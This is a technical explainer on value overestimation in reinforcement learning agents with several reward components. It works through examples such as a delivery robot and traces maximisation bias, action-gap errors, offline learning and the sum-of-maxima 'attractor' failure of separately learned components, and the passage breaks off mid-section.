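# Value overestimation in reinforcement learning with several reward components

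## Reward components, value estimates and why taking a maximum inflates them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results with numbers called rewards. Many agents choose actions by estimating how much reward each one will bring in the long run. Overestimation means that an estimate is higher than the true expected amount. It is harmful when it makes a poor action look like the best one. Agents whose reward has several parts, such as progress, fuel use and a crash penalty, often keep a separate estimate for each part, so overestimation can arise in more places.

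### A delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a depot with one parcel. Delivering it earns 10 points, and each unit of battery charge used subtracts 1 point. The robot can reach the customer's door in one step by climbing a steep ramp, which uses 4 units of charge. It can also take a flat road, which takes two steps, stopping at a square halfway, and uses 1 unit of charge per step. The task ends when the parcel arrives.

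The depot and the square are states, and the ramp and the road are the actions available to the robot at the depot. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a 10-point delivery counts for 9 points if it happens one step later.

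The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. The ramp has a Q-value of 10 − 4 = 6. The road gives −1 point now and 10 − 1 = 9 points a step later, so its Q-value is −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. The greedy action is the one with the highest Q-value under the agent's current estimates. If the estimates are right, the greedy action is the road, and the action gap, the difference between the two Q-values, is 1.1 points.

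A new robot knows none of these numbers. Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, learns them one move at a time. After each move, the agent shifts its estimate for the action it took some fraction of the way towards a target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Updating an estimate towards a target that itself contains an estimate is called bootstrapping. It lets the robot learn about the road before the trip ends, but a wrong value at the square then produces a wrong target at the depot. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent actually takes next.

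### Splitting the reward

The robot could receive its two rewards as a vector, with one reward component for deliveries and one for energy. The component value Q_k(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from component k alone. The composite value is the sum of the component values, each weighted by w_k.

For a fixed policy the composite value is exactly the ordinary Q-value. If the total reward at every step is Σ w_k r_k, then the return is a weighted sum of the components' returns, and the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations:

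Q(s,a) = E[Σ_t γ^t Σ_k w_k r_k,t] = Σ_k w_k E[Σ_t γ^t r_k,t] = Σ_k w_k Q_k(s,a)

With both weights at 1, the robot's numbers are:

| Action at the depot | Delivery value | Energy value | Composite value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ramp | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Road | 9 | −1.9 | 7.1 |

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) builds this identity into a family of standard algorithms. Linearity is less restrictive than it sounds, because each component can be any function of the state and action. In one test task, landing a simulated spacecraft, the components include a reward for landing, penalties for crashing and for two kinds of engine use, and smaller terms for staying upright and slow. The environment already added these terms together, and MacGlashan and colleagues gave them to the learner separately.

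A policy's component values don't depend on the weights, so a designer can change the weights and recompute the policy's total value without any new learning. If the penalty per unit of charge were only 0.2 points, the ramp would be worth 9.2 and the road 8.62, so the ramp would be the better choice. Recomputing the totals is enough here because the robot has no decisions left after the depot. In a longer task, the component values would still describe the old policy, which may no longer be a good one under the new weights.

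The identity also requires every component value to refer to the same future actions, a condition that is easy to break. If the delivery value is calculated as if the robot will hurry from now on, and the energy value as if it will crawl, their sum describes a trip that no robot can make. This is the sum-of-maxima error, which a later section covers.

### Known weights or an open question

A vector of rewards can mean two different things. One is a decomposed reward, where the designer has already chosen the weights. There is a single objective, and the designer could have given the agent only the total. The designer splits the reward to help the people who build and inspect the agent.

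*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the benefit of estimating a separate value for each reward component with a household robot that breaks a vase. Asked why it did not swerve, an agent with a single value can only report that swerving scored 3.451 lower, while an agent with separate values can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner may reply that the agent overestimated the risk to the dog, which is an error in one component value, or that such a small risk was acceptable, which is a fault in how the agent weighed the outcomes. Only the first is a value-estimation problem, and an auditor who sees just the total cannot tell which occurred.

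In a multi-objective problem, how to weigh the objectives is undecided or cannot be expressed as fixed weights. Without further information, the agent cannot rank all its options. For example, one policy may deliver faster while another uses less energy, so neither is better on both counts. A utility function settles this by turning a vector of values into one number or ranking. If the function is linear and known in advance, the problem reduces to an ordinary single-objective one, but this does not work if the function is unknown during training or changes later. Hayes and colleagues give the example of military purchasing, where plans run for a decade or more and each new government brings its own priorities.

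Reward components are also hard to combine into a single reward when the utility function is non-linear. Suppose the robot's operator wants the parcel delivered as early as possible, using no more than 3 units of charge. The first unit hardly matters but the fourth breaks the limit, so no fixed penalty per unit, applied at each step, can express the rule.

### Why the maximum is too high

The oldest source of overestimation arises even with a single reward. Suppose four lanes lead out of the square, each with a true value of 9. The robot's estimates of these values have small errors that average zero, so each estimate is unbiased on its own. But the Q-learning target uses the largest of the four estimates, which will usually have a positive error, and the resulting overestimation is called maximisation bias.

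The general statement is a case of Jensen's inequality. For estimates Q̂ whose errors have mean zero,

E[max Q̂(s,a)] ≥ max E[Q̂(s,a)] = max Q(s,a)

Equality holds only if the same action comes out on top however the errors fall.

Suppose two actions have equal true value, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The average error is zero in expectation, and the expected distance between the two errors is 2σ/√π, so taking the maximum gives a bias of σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. The bias is 1.03σ with four equal actions and 1.54σ with ten, and it keeps growing, though more slowly, as actions are added. *QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of teams of agents, gives an upper bound of σ√(2 ln n) for n actions. The problem is worse for teams because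 each added member multiplies the number of joint actions.

For a given amount of noise, the bias is largest when all the actions have the same true value. If one lane were far better than the others, its estimate would nearly always be the largest and the bias would almost vanish. The bias also depends on how independent the errors are. If all four estimates were wrong by the same amount, the maximum would be wrong by exactly that amount, and its errors would average out to zero.

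A neural network's value estimates are noisy partly because it has to generalise from states it has seen to others, which causes approximation errors. Random rewards also make estimates noisy, even when the values are stored in a plain table. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, ran Q-learning on a task with a single state, where every action gave a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, so the highest true value was 0. After 10,000 updates, the highest estimate was above 0 for every number of actions they tried, and it was higher with 80 actions than with 20.

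More data reduces overestimation in tabular learning, but slowly. For a similar small task with k actions, *ADDQ* (2025) proves that the expected overestimation after n episodes is at least of the order of σ√(k log k)/√n under any sufficiently exploratory rule. If the overestimation shrinks at the same rate as this bound, halving it takes four times as many episodes.

An experiment in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) traces overestimation to the maximum. It added zero-mean normal noise to the next-state values in the targets of both Q-learning and Sarsa. Q-learning, which takes the maximum of these values, converged faster, but to values above the optimal ones. Sarsa's target, computed there as an average over the policy's actions, barely changed because zero-mean noise averages out. Sarsa lacks this source of error but may have others.

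### How the error travels backwards

Bootstrapping spreads a local error to other states. Suppose the errors at the square have a standard deviation of 1 point. The largest of the four estimates there is then 10.03 on average instead of 9, and the target for taking the road becomes −1 + 0.9 × 10.03 = 8.03, against a true value of 7.1. The inflated value then passes to any state from which the robot reaches the depot. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) describes this as a feedback loop in which overestimated values propagate backwards to other estimates.

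Discounting multiplies the inherited error by γ at each step, so it shrinks, but each new state with a tie adds more. If every step adds an overshoot of c, the error far from the goal approaches γc/(1 − γ). With c = 1.03 and γ = 0.9, that is about 9.3 points, nearly the value of a whole delivery. This calculation assumes the worst case, in which every step has a new tie and the noise never decreases.

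The inflation is also uneven. The ramp ends the task at once, so its target contains no maximum and its estimate stays near 6. Here the error favours the road, which is the better route anyway. If the ramp were worth 7.5, the agent would wrongly prefer the road because of its inflated estimate of 8.03.

Estimates that are too low only partly offset those that are too high, because the maximum tends to select actions with high estimates and pass over those with low ones. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, analysed positive and negative errors separately and proved a bound on how fast each decays. The bound for positive errors can decrease more slowly than the bound for negative errors. Lee notes that this difference between upper bounds does not show that positive errors last longer in every run, but also constructed examples in which they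 do.

### The 1993 result

The analysis goes back to Thrun and Schwartz's *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993). At the time, attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks often failed, even when the network could represent a suitable value function. Thrun and Schwartz proposed systematic overestimation as a prime cause.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993) modelled the errors in the value estimates as independent and uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. If n actions are equally good, the maximum estimate exceeds their true value by c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, which inflates each target by γc, where γ is the discount factor. They expected overestimation to be close to this upper limit in navigation tasks, where many movements lead to places of about equal value, and much smaller in games, where few moves are good.

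Their best-known result concerns the discount factor. Take a task with deterministic moves in which the only reward is 1 point for reaching the goal. For the agent to find its way, values along the best path must rise towards the goal. The last action on the path, which enters the goal, has a value of 1. The action before it should have a value of γ, but with the overshoot its value becomes γ(1 + c). If that exceeds 1, being further from the goal looks better than reaching it. Hence the condition: under maximal, repeated overestimation along an optimal path, one should expect Q-learning to fail to learn an optimal policy if

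γ > 1/(1 + c)

With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, c is 0.067 and the limit on the discount factor γ is 0.9375, which is lower than many practitioners would want. Thrun and Schwartz also considered a path on which the agent has already learned every value but the first correctly, and found that the errors must then be even smaller if the path is long. With 60 steps and five actions, ε has to stay below 0.00943, less than a hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal.

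They tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal around an obstacle, using six kinds of function approximator. The best one still failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. This fits the theory but doesn't show that overestimation was the cause, because a discount factor near 1 also brings neighbouring values closer together, so even unbiased noise can put them in the wrong order. More direct evidence is that the values in one of the weaker networks frequently exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return could be higher than 1.

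The theorem gives an expectation under the worst case and assumes independent errors, though Thrun and Schwartz noted that the errors of real function approximators are generally not independent. The condition is sometimes stated too strongly, as when Korkmaz (2024) writes in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that Q-learning "will fail" once γ passes the limit. The formula is more useful as a warning about high discount factors than as a threshold to compute for a particular agent.

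### How researchers see it now

The early remedies did not eliminate overestimation. Nagarajan and colleagues report that it persists in Double DQN, a widely used deep-learning adaptation of Double Q-learning, which chooses the next action with one estimate and values it with another. Researchers now treat maximisation bias as one of several causes of unstable learning.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* that bias in the targets interacts with two other problems. First, noise can change the greedy action where the action gap is small, even if it leaves the values unbiased, and this changes the experience the agent collects. Second, when a network trains many times on the same data, a few parameters can grow very large while the rest hardly change, which makes the network slower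 to adapt.

They also describe a feedback loop that does not depend on random noise. Networks often represent consecutive states similarly, so a reward for an action in one state also raises the estimate for that action in the next. That action then tends to have the highest estimate in the next state, which raises the first estimate again. For a single repeated transition with reward r, the estimate levels off at r/(1 − γ), or ten times the reward when γ = 0.9. This is the value of receiving the reward at every step forever.

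As evidence, Chen and colleagues counted how often the next action with the highest estimated value in the Atari game *Alien* was the same as the action just taken, and found that this happened much more often than expected. This is suggestive, but a player who sensibly keeps moving in one direction would produce a similar count.

### Three ways for a composite value to go wrong

An agent with several reward components can overestimate values because of noise, because it learns the components separately, or because it combines them non-linearly. A fix for one of these causes may have no effect on the others.

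Noise inflates the maximum as it does for a single reward, but the composite value includes errors from every component. If two components each have a weight of 1 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the composite error has a standard deviation of 1.41 points. This larger error makes the maximum over composite values overshoot by more.

Learning the components separately can cause errors even when the value estimates contain no noise. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied agents that add up the values of several independent learners and take the action with the highest sum. The overall behaviour was suboptimal when each learner used Q-learning on its own reward, but optimal when each used Sarsa. Q-learning causes the error because each component's update assumes that the next action will be the one that maximises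 that component's own value.

Adding the same amount to the values of all actions does not change how a weighted sum ranks them, but Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) showed in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that it can reverse the ranking under a non-linear utility function. If the robot's energy values are all 1 point too high, for example, the ramp appears to use 3 units of charge instead of 4. It then meets the operator's limit of 3, and the robot chooses it because it is faster.

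## When an error in one component changes the chosen action

When an agent ranks actions by composite value, even large errors in the component values don't change its choice as long as the best action still ranks first. For a linear objective, a short calculation shows when errors will change the choice.

Let a be the best action in some state and b a rival. Write e_k(a) for the error in component k for action a, which is the estimate minus the true value. The estimated composite value of b exceeds that of a by

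Σ w_k[e_k(b) − e_k(a)] − Δ

where Δ is the action gap between them. So the agent prefers b exactly when

Σ w_k[e_k(b) − e_k(a)] > Δ

Only the difference in error between the two actions matters, and the absolute size of the errors drops out. Suppose action a has true component values of 6 and 4, action b has 7 and 1, and both weights are 1. The gap is 2 points. An error of +3 in component 1 reverses the choice if it affects b alone, and changes nothing if it affects both actions:

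| Error in component 1 | Estimates for a | Estimates for b | Greedy action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 + 4 = 10 | 7 + 1 = 8 | a |
| +3 for b only | 6 + 4 = 10 | 10 + 1 = 11 | b |
| +3 for both | 9 + 4 = 13 | 10 + 1 = 11 | a |

Vamplew and colleagues tested both kinds of error on a small treasure-hunting task with ten options, which trade treasure against time. They skipped the learning, added positive errors directly to the true values and counted wrong choices over 1,000 trials. Under a linear objective, adding a different random amount to each value sometimes changed the choice, but adding the same amount to every value never did, even at 5 points.

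An auditor will rarely know the error for each action but may know a limit on it. If no composite estimate is wrong by more than ε, two errors differ by at most 2ε, so the greedy action is correct wherever the gap is larger than 2ε. Farahmand (*Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, 2011) used this fact, for a single reward and two actions, to explain why agents often behave almost optimally while their value estimates are still poor. In a test task with a chain of 500 states, the value error shrank by about 5% per iteration and the loss in performance by about 9%. With several components, ε is at most Σ |w_k|ε_k, where ε_k is the limit for component k.

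An agent can fail this test and still choose correctly, as in the last row of the table, where the errors are three times the limit of half the gap. A failed test is therefore a reason to look more closely at that state. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses the same limit to examine how much of an agent's stored experience comes from states with a gap of 2ε or less, because the error can change the greedy action only in those states.

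### Random errors

Now suppose the estimates are right on average but noisy. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 points in component 1 and 0.5 in component 2. (The figures for this example are worked arithmetic, not measurements of a trained agent.)

The composite error for each action has a variance of 3² + 0.5² = 9.25. Comparing two actions involves two such errors, which doubles the variance to 18.5 and gives a standard deviation of 4.3. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also doubles the variance when comparing two noisy reward scores. The agent chooses the wrong action when the difference in error exceeds the gap of 2 points, which happens about 32% of the time.

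Component 1 accounts for 9/9.25, or 97%, of the error variance. If the standard deviation of its error were 0.5, the same as component 2's, the agent would choose the wrong action only about 2% of the time. Eliminating component 2's error instead would leave the rate at about 32%.

How much the agent loses also depends on the gap. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) points out that noise does the most harm when it is about as large as the gap. If the gap is tiny, the agent often chooses wrongly but loses little, and if it is very large, the agent rarely chooses wrongly. With the noise above, the agent loses an average of 0.23 points per decision when the gap is 0.5 points, 0.64 when it is 2 and 0.10 when it is 10. However, if a bad action leads to a region where the values are heavily inflated, bootstrapping can make that action look best despite a large gap.

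More data can average out noise but not a consistent bias. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), which concerns value estimates for language-model agents, analyses an agent that repeatedly tries actions and keeps a running average of their scores. If two actions differ in true value by Δ and each score can be biased by up to B, the difference between their average scores can shrink to Δ − 2B. The paper's upper bound on the agent's total loss holds only if Δ − 2B is positive, and its main term grows with 1/(Δ − 2B)². With a Δ of 2 and a B of 0.9, that factor is 100 times larger than with no bias.

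### Which component is most inflated

Maximisation bias also arises outside reinforcement learning. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it in business decisions, where the chosen project tends to be worth less than estimated. In an example with three options whose true values are 2 points apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time, yet the chosen option's value is still 0.21 points below its estimate on average (corrected in 2007 from 0.05). An inflated estimate is therefore weak evidence that the choice was wrong.

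With several components, most of the inflation is likely to be in the noisiest one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the underlying algebra for a score that is the sum of a true value and independent noise. Selecting for high scores selects partly for true value and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. The same reasoning applies to a sum of component errors. If they are independent and normal, with standard deviations σ_k, component k's expected share of the chosen action's inflation is

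w_k²σ_k² / Σ_j w_j²σ_j²

In the example, when the agent wrongly chooses b, it overestimates b's component 1 by 2.3 points on average and b's component 2 by only 0.06. It also underestimates a's component 1 by 2.3 points. Even when the agent correctly chooses a, it overestimates a's component 1 by 1.1 points.

The formula shows where to look first, but a particular mistake may still come from a less noisy component. The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful when one network predicts all the components. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows how much this assumption can matter in a related problem, where a true goal is measured with noise. If the goal and the error are normally distributed, error makes up more of a high score when their covariance is positive and less when it is negative. When component errors are correlated, each component's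 share has to be calculated from the covariance between its weighted error and the total error, so two components with large errors that usually cancel may do little damage.

### Weights, reward scale and rare events

The composite value multiplies each component's error by that component's weight, so doubling the weight doubles the error's contribution and quadruples the variance of that contribution. In the example, a weight of 2 on component 1 raises the chance of a wrong choice from 32% to 45%, partly because the gap also shrinks to 1 point. Doubling both weights would not change the chance of a wrong choice, because the gap would double too.

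The units of a reward matter in the same way. A designer can express a crash penalty as −100 with a weight of 1, or as −1 with a weight of 100. Both give the same objective, but in the second version an error of 0.05 in the crash value looks negligible but changes the composite value by 5 points. An auditor should multiply each error by its weight before comparing components.

Rare rewards are hard to estimate from limited experience. Suppose an action causes a crash 1% of the time, and each crash carries a penalty of 100 points. The expected penalty is 1 point per attempt. After 100 attempts, there is a 37% chance that the agent has never crashed, in which case a simple average estimates the crash penalty as zero. A fuel penalty of exactly 1 point per attempt has the same expected value, but the agent learns it from one attempt.

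MacGlashan and colleagues found a case of this in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Even an untrained policy seldom ended an episode by failing, so the stored experience contained few such endings. An ending has a large effect on every component because it stops all future progress, control penalties and bonuses for staying healthy. The rare examples produced very large errors that destabilised learning, and the agent with separate component values did much worse than one with a single value. When the researchers removed these endings, the two agents performed similarly. The researchers suggest that the single-value agent suffered less because positive and negative components partly cancel in the total.

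Delayed rewards can also cause errors, as in their spacecraft-landing task. The simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait, so the agent cannot tell how soon the reward will come. Over the last 25 steps of successful landings, the root mean square error in the landing value was 5.61. Adding how long the craft had been still to the observations reduced the error to 1.05. More training on the original observations could not have supplied this information.

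In the same task, the estimated value of the crash component was sometimes positive, although a crash can only lose points. This error was most pronounced when the agent stored 20,000 steps of experience instead of a million. MacGlashan and colleagues added constraints that kept the estimate negative. This made the estimate easier to interpret but did not improve the policy, so an impossible component value may have no effect on behaviour.

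### What normalising rewards changes

Designers often normalise rewards, for instance by dividing each component by its standard deviation. This can help a network learn, because a component with large numbers would otherwise dominate the training updates, but it does not by itself make the agent's choices more reliable.

Suppose the designer divides component 1 in the example by 3. Its values become 2 and 2.33, and the standard deviation of its error falls from 3 to 1. If both weights stay at 1, the chance of a wrong choice falls from 32% to about 5%. But the objective has changed, since a point of the original component 1 now counts for only a third as much. Restoring the old objective requires a weight of 3 on component 1, which brings back the original error and the 32% chance of a wrong choice. Normalising reduces mistakes on the original objective only if the network then learns more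 accurate values.

MacGlashan and colleagues used conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which changes how much each component contributes to a training update without changing the objective. It gives less weight to large gradients that conflict with the others. CAGrad largely restored the agent's performance on Ant. The researchers expect it to be most useful where the components' returns differ greatly in size.

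Normalising has two further limits in work on language models, where some algorithms sample several answers to a prompt and score each relative to the group. These findings concern relative scores, not Q-values. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) shows that normalising each component separately generally gives a different result from normalising the total. The difference is small when the components are nearly independent, when there are few of them or when the groups are large. *JudgePanel* (2026) addresses components that have become nearly constant across answers and so give no useful signal after normalisation. It raises the weights of components below a target score and lowers the weights of the others. That may help training, but the agent's objective then changes over time.

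### Correcting an estimate by trying the action

An agent that keeps acting can correct its overestimate of an action. Suppose its estimate of b's component 1 is 3 points too high, and taking b ends the task, so each attempt gives b's true return. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that return, the error falls below 2 points after four attempts, and the agent goes back to a.

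Trying b does not reveal that the agent has underrated a. In the noisy example, when the agent wrongly chooses b, its estimate for a averages 7.6, which is 2.4 points too low. Even if the agent then learns that b is worth exactly 8, b still looks better than a. To find the error, the agent has to explore by sometimes taking actions that look worse.

Bootstrapping makes correction even less reliable. If b leads to another state with an inflated value, the target is inflated every time the agent tries b. In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) compared learning from true values with learning from bootstrapped targets in small tasks. They gave the network every possible transition, so missing data could not explain the results. The error in the states that the policy visited most fell when the network learned from true values, but tended to grow over long periods when it learned from bootstrapped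 targets.

A tree of seven states, where only the final moves earn a reward, illustrates the cause. Every attempt starts at the root, but each of the four end states gets only some of the visits, so their values improve slowly. In the meantime, the agent copies the errors up the tree. Because the network treats some states as similar, these updates can also spoil values that were already right.

Kumar and colleagues found that learning was significantly worse with sparse, noisy or delayed rewards. Crash penalties and bonuses for finishing typically have these features, so self-correction may be weakest for the components that need it most. Their remedy gives more weight to stored transitions whose targets are likely to be accurate. On several simulated robot tasks, it achieved a final success rate 50% higher than that of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm.

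### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try new actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the maximum in the Q-learning target can select an action that was never taken in that state, so the network has to estimate its value without data for that action. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the estimate is too high, no new transitions arrive to correct it.

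The same dataset may cover some reward components much better than others. Logs from careful drivers, for example, contain plenty of information about fuel use and almost none about crashes. If the network estimates a crash value near zero for a reckless manoeuvre, that action looks fast and safe, and the logs contain no data to correct the error.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained agents offline on three datasets from a simulated hopping robot. The first contained all the experience from another agent's training, with extra random movement for variety. The second came from an agent that controlled the robot and learned from the same data at the same time as the offline agent. The third contained a million steps by a trained expert. The offline agent's value estimates were unstable or diverged on all three datasets.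 On the second, it did much worse than the agent controlling the robot, whose estimates stayed stable. On the third, it soon preferred actions that the expert had not taken.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the side-by-side experiment to 57 Atari games. An active agent played, and a passive agent with the same design learned from identical data. The passive agent generally learned poorly. In about 12 games it strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew with training. After 100 million steps, the two agents' greedy actions differed in more than 75% of states on average.

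However, overestimation was not the main cause. In tests on four games, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent the same targets as the active one. This stopped it from overestimating relative to the active agent, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. It also failed when it learned with Sarsa or directly from observed returns, neither of which involves a maximum. They conclude that the network generalises badly to actions that are rare in the data, and that bootstrapping amplifies the error. This fits the error-versus-gap condition, since removing the general inflation does not help if the remaining errors differ between actions.

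More training on the same data made the passive agent worse. When 10–20% of its training data came from its own play, the performance gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. If a system can act safely in a simulator or under supervision, collecting some fresh experience may help more than further training on old logs.

A direct correction to the values can be too strong. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared estimated values with measured returns on two datasets from a simulated walking robot. The error shrank as the correction became stronger, but eventually grew again, probably because the values were then too low.

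These experiments all used a single reward, and evidence on offline agents with several components is thin. *FAST-Q* (2025) describes one such agent, which predicts several reward measures and uses the lower of two value estimates to limit overestimation. Its developers could not train it with a discount factor above 0.7, which they list as a drawback of splitting the value. At 0.7, a reward ten steps away counts for less than 3% of its full amount, so the agent can barely plan that far ahead. The developers did not establish whether overestimation or the harder prediction task caused this limit.

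## What goes wrong when each component is learned separately

The simplest way to learn several component values is to run Q-learning once for each component and add the results. Each component's target then contains its own maximum, and these maxima can come from different actions. The composite value can therefore be too high even if every component value is exactly right for its own reward.

### One Q-learner per component

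In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) built an agent of this kind, usually known as HRA. A single neural network has several output heads, one for each component, and the heads can share the lower layers. After each move, every head learns from the same transition. Head k shifts its estimate for the action taken towards

target_k = r_k + γ max Q_k(s′,a′)

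and the agent takes the action with the highest Σ w_k Q_k(s,a). In HRA all the weights are 1.

Given enough experience and a network that can represent the values, each head learns the value of acting optimally for its own component. Van Seijen and colleagues knew that the sum of these values generally differs from the optimal composite value, but accepted this because they wanted values that are easier to learn and still lead to good, if not optimal, behaviour.

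### Why the sum is too high without any noise

For any action a, a component's value is at most that component's own maximum, so Q_k(s,a) ≤ max_b Q_k(s,b). Multiplying by non-negative weights and adding up the components gives

Σ w_k Q_k(s,a) ≤ Σ w_k max_b Q_k(s,b)

This is true of every action, including the one with the highest sum. Hence

Σ w_k max_a Q_k(s,a) ≥ max_a Σ w_k Q_k(s,a)

The two sides are equal only if one action is best for every component with a positive weight. For the delivery robot, the ramp has the best delivery value, 10, and the road has the best energy value, −1.9. The separate maxima add up to 8.1, but the best route is worth only 7.1. If the robot were one step from the depot, its estimate of the value of going there would be 0.9 points too high.

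The weights have to be non-negative. Suppose the designer records energy use as a positive number and gives it a weight of −1. The energy component's maximum is then 4, because its update is based on the robot using as much charge as possible. The total is 10 − 4 = 6, which is too low. Writing penalties as negative rewards with positive weights is safer.

The same reasoning applies to whole sequences of actions. No component can have a higher value under the best composite policy than under its own best policy, so the sum of the separately optimal values is at least the optimal composite value. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) proves this by induction over the updates, for both deterministic and random transitions. The proof uses exact values, so the overestimation does not depend on noise, and more data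 only brings the estimates closer to the wrong total. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) describes an agent that acts on such a sum as "optimistic" because it assumes it can achieve all the optimal returns at once.

It is possible to say exactly how this optimism changes the agent's behaviour. Let d(s) be the difference between the two sides of the inequality in state s, which measures how much the components disagree there. Adding up the component targets shows that the summed values Q_Σ satisfy

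Q_Σ(s,a) = E[r + γ d(s′) + γ max Q_Σ(s′,a′)]

This is the ordinary equation for optimal values, except that the reward includes a bonus of γ d(s′). The agent therefore acts optimally for a different task, one that also rewards it for entering states where its components disagree. Adamczyk and colleagues derive a lower bound of the same form, under which the overestimate can't exceed the largest discounted total of these bonuses that any policy could collect.

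An auditor can calculate d(s) directly from the agent's component estimates. A large d(s) in a frequently visited state is a warning sign, though noise in the estimates also tends to raise it.

Related results come from a variant of reinforcement learning that rewards the agent for acting somewhat randomly. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds that the error grows with the length of the task and is zero when the task lasts one step, since there are no later actions on which the components' policies could differ. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) gives an upper bound on the overestimate that depends on how far the components' policies diverge. But two deterministic policies have infinite divergence unless they are identical, so this bound is not useful for an agent that always takes the greedy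 action.

### An agent that waits forever

At worst, an agent trained with separate Q-learning may never finish anything, as Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) showed in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*.

In their simplest example, the agent can wait, go to goal 1 or go to goal 2. Reaching either goal ends the task. Suppose each goal is worth 1 point to its own component and γ is 0.9:

| Action | Component 1 | Component 2 | Sum | True composite value |
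| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 at best |
| Go to goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Component 1's value for waiting includes the reward for going to goal 1 on the next step, and component 2's value includes the reward for going to goal 2. The agent can't do both, but the sum counts both rewards. The agent therefore waits, faces the same choice on the next step, and waits again, so its actual return is 0.

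Experience does not correct this mistake. After each wait, component 1's target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which equals its current estimate. The same is true of component 2, so neither estimate changes. Random exploration may take the agent to a goal, but the values of the goals were already right, so the agent will still prefer waiting next time.

With rewards r₁ and r₂, waiting looks best if γ(r₁ + r₂) is larger than either reward. This happens whenever γ is above 0.5 for equal rewards, or above 0.75 for rewards of 3 and 1. More goals make the problem worse, because with ten equal goals any γ above 0.1 is enough. Breaking ties at random would not help, because waiting has a strictly higher score than going to either goal.

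Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. Formally, a state s is an attractor if

max_a Σ w_k Q_k(s,a) < γ Σ w_k max_a Q_k(s,a)

where the actions do not include staying put. The right-hand side is the score that staying put would have if it were available and cost nothing. An agent can also get stuck without standing still, by moving around a group of similar states and never choosing to finish.

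Attractors also arise when the goals are compatible. Suppose an agent on an open grid has a wall immediately to its south, and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. Each fruit has its own component and is worth 1 point, and the episode continues after the agent eats one. Moving towards a fruit brings the agent closer to that fruit but further from the other two, so the sum for each of these moves is γ + 2γ³. Bumping into the wall leaves all three fruits two steps away, for a sum of 3γ². The wall wins if

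3γ² > γ + 2γ³, or equivalently (2γ − 1)(γ − 1) < 0

which is true for every γ between 0.5 and 1. At 0.9, the wall scores 2.43 and each fruit 2.36. The agent walks into the wall indefinitely, although collecting the three fruits in turn would be worth 1.88.

Learning the components separately can also fail with a single goal if another component is a penalty. Suppose the delivery robot can also wait at the depot without using any charge. The delivery component's value for waiting is 9, because it is learned as if the robot will take the ramp on the next step. The energy component's value for waiting is 0, because it is learned as if the robot will never leave. The sum is 9, which is higher than the road's 7.1, so the parcel stays at the depot.

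### When attractors cannot occur

Laroche and colleagues prove that there are no attractors if every component satisfies

Q_k(s,a) ≥ γ max Q_k(s,a′)

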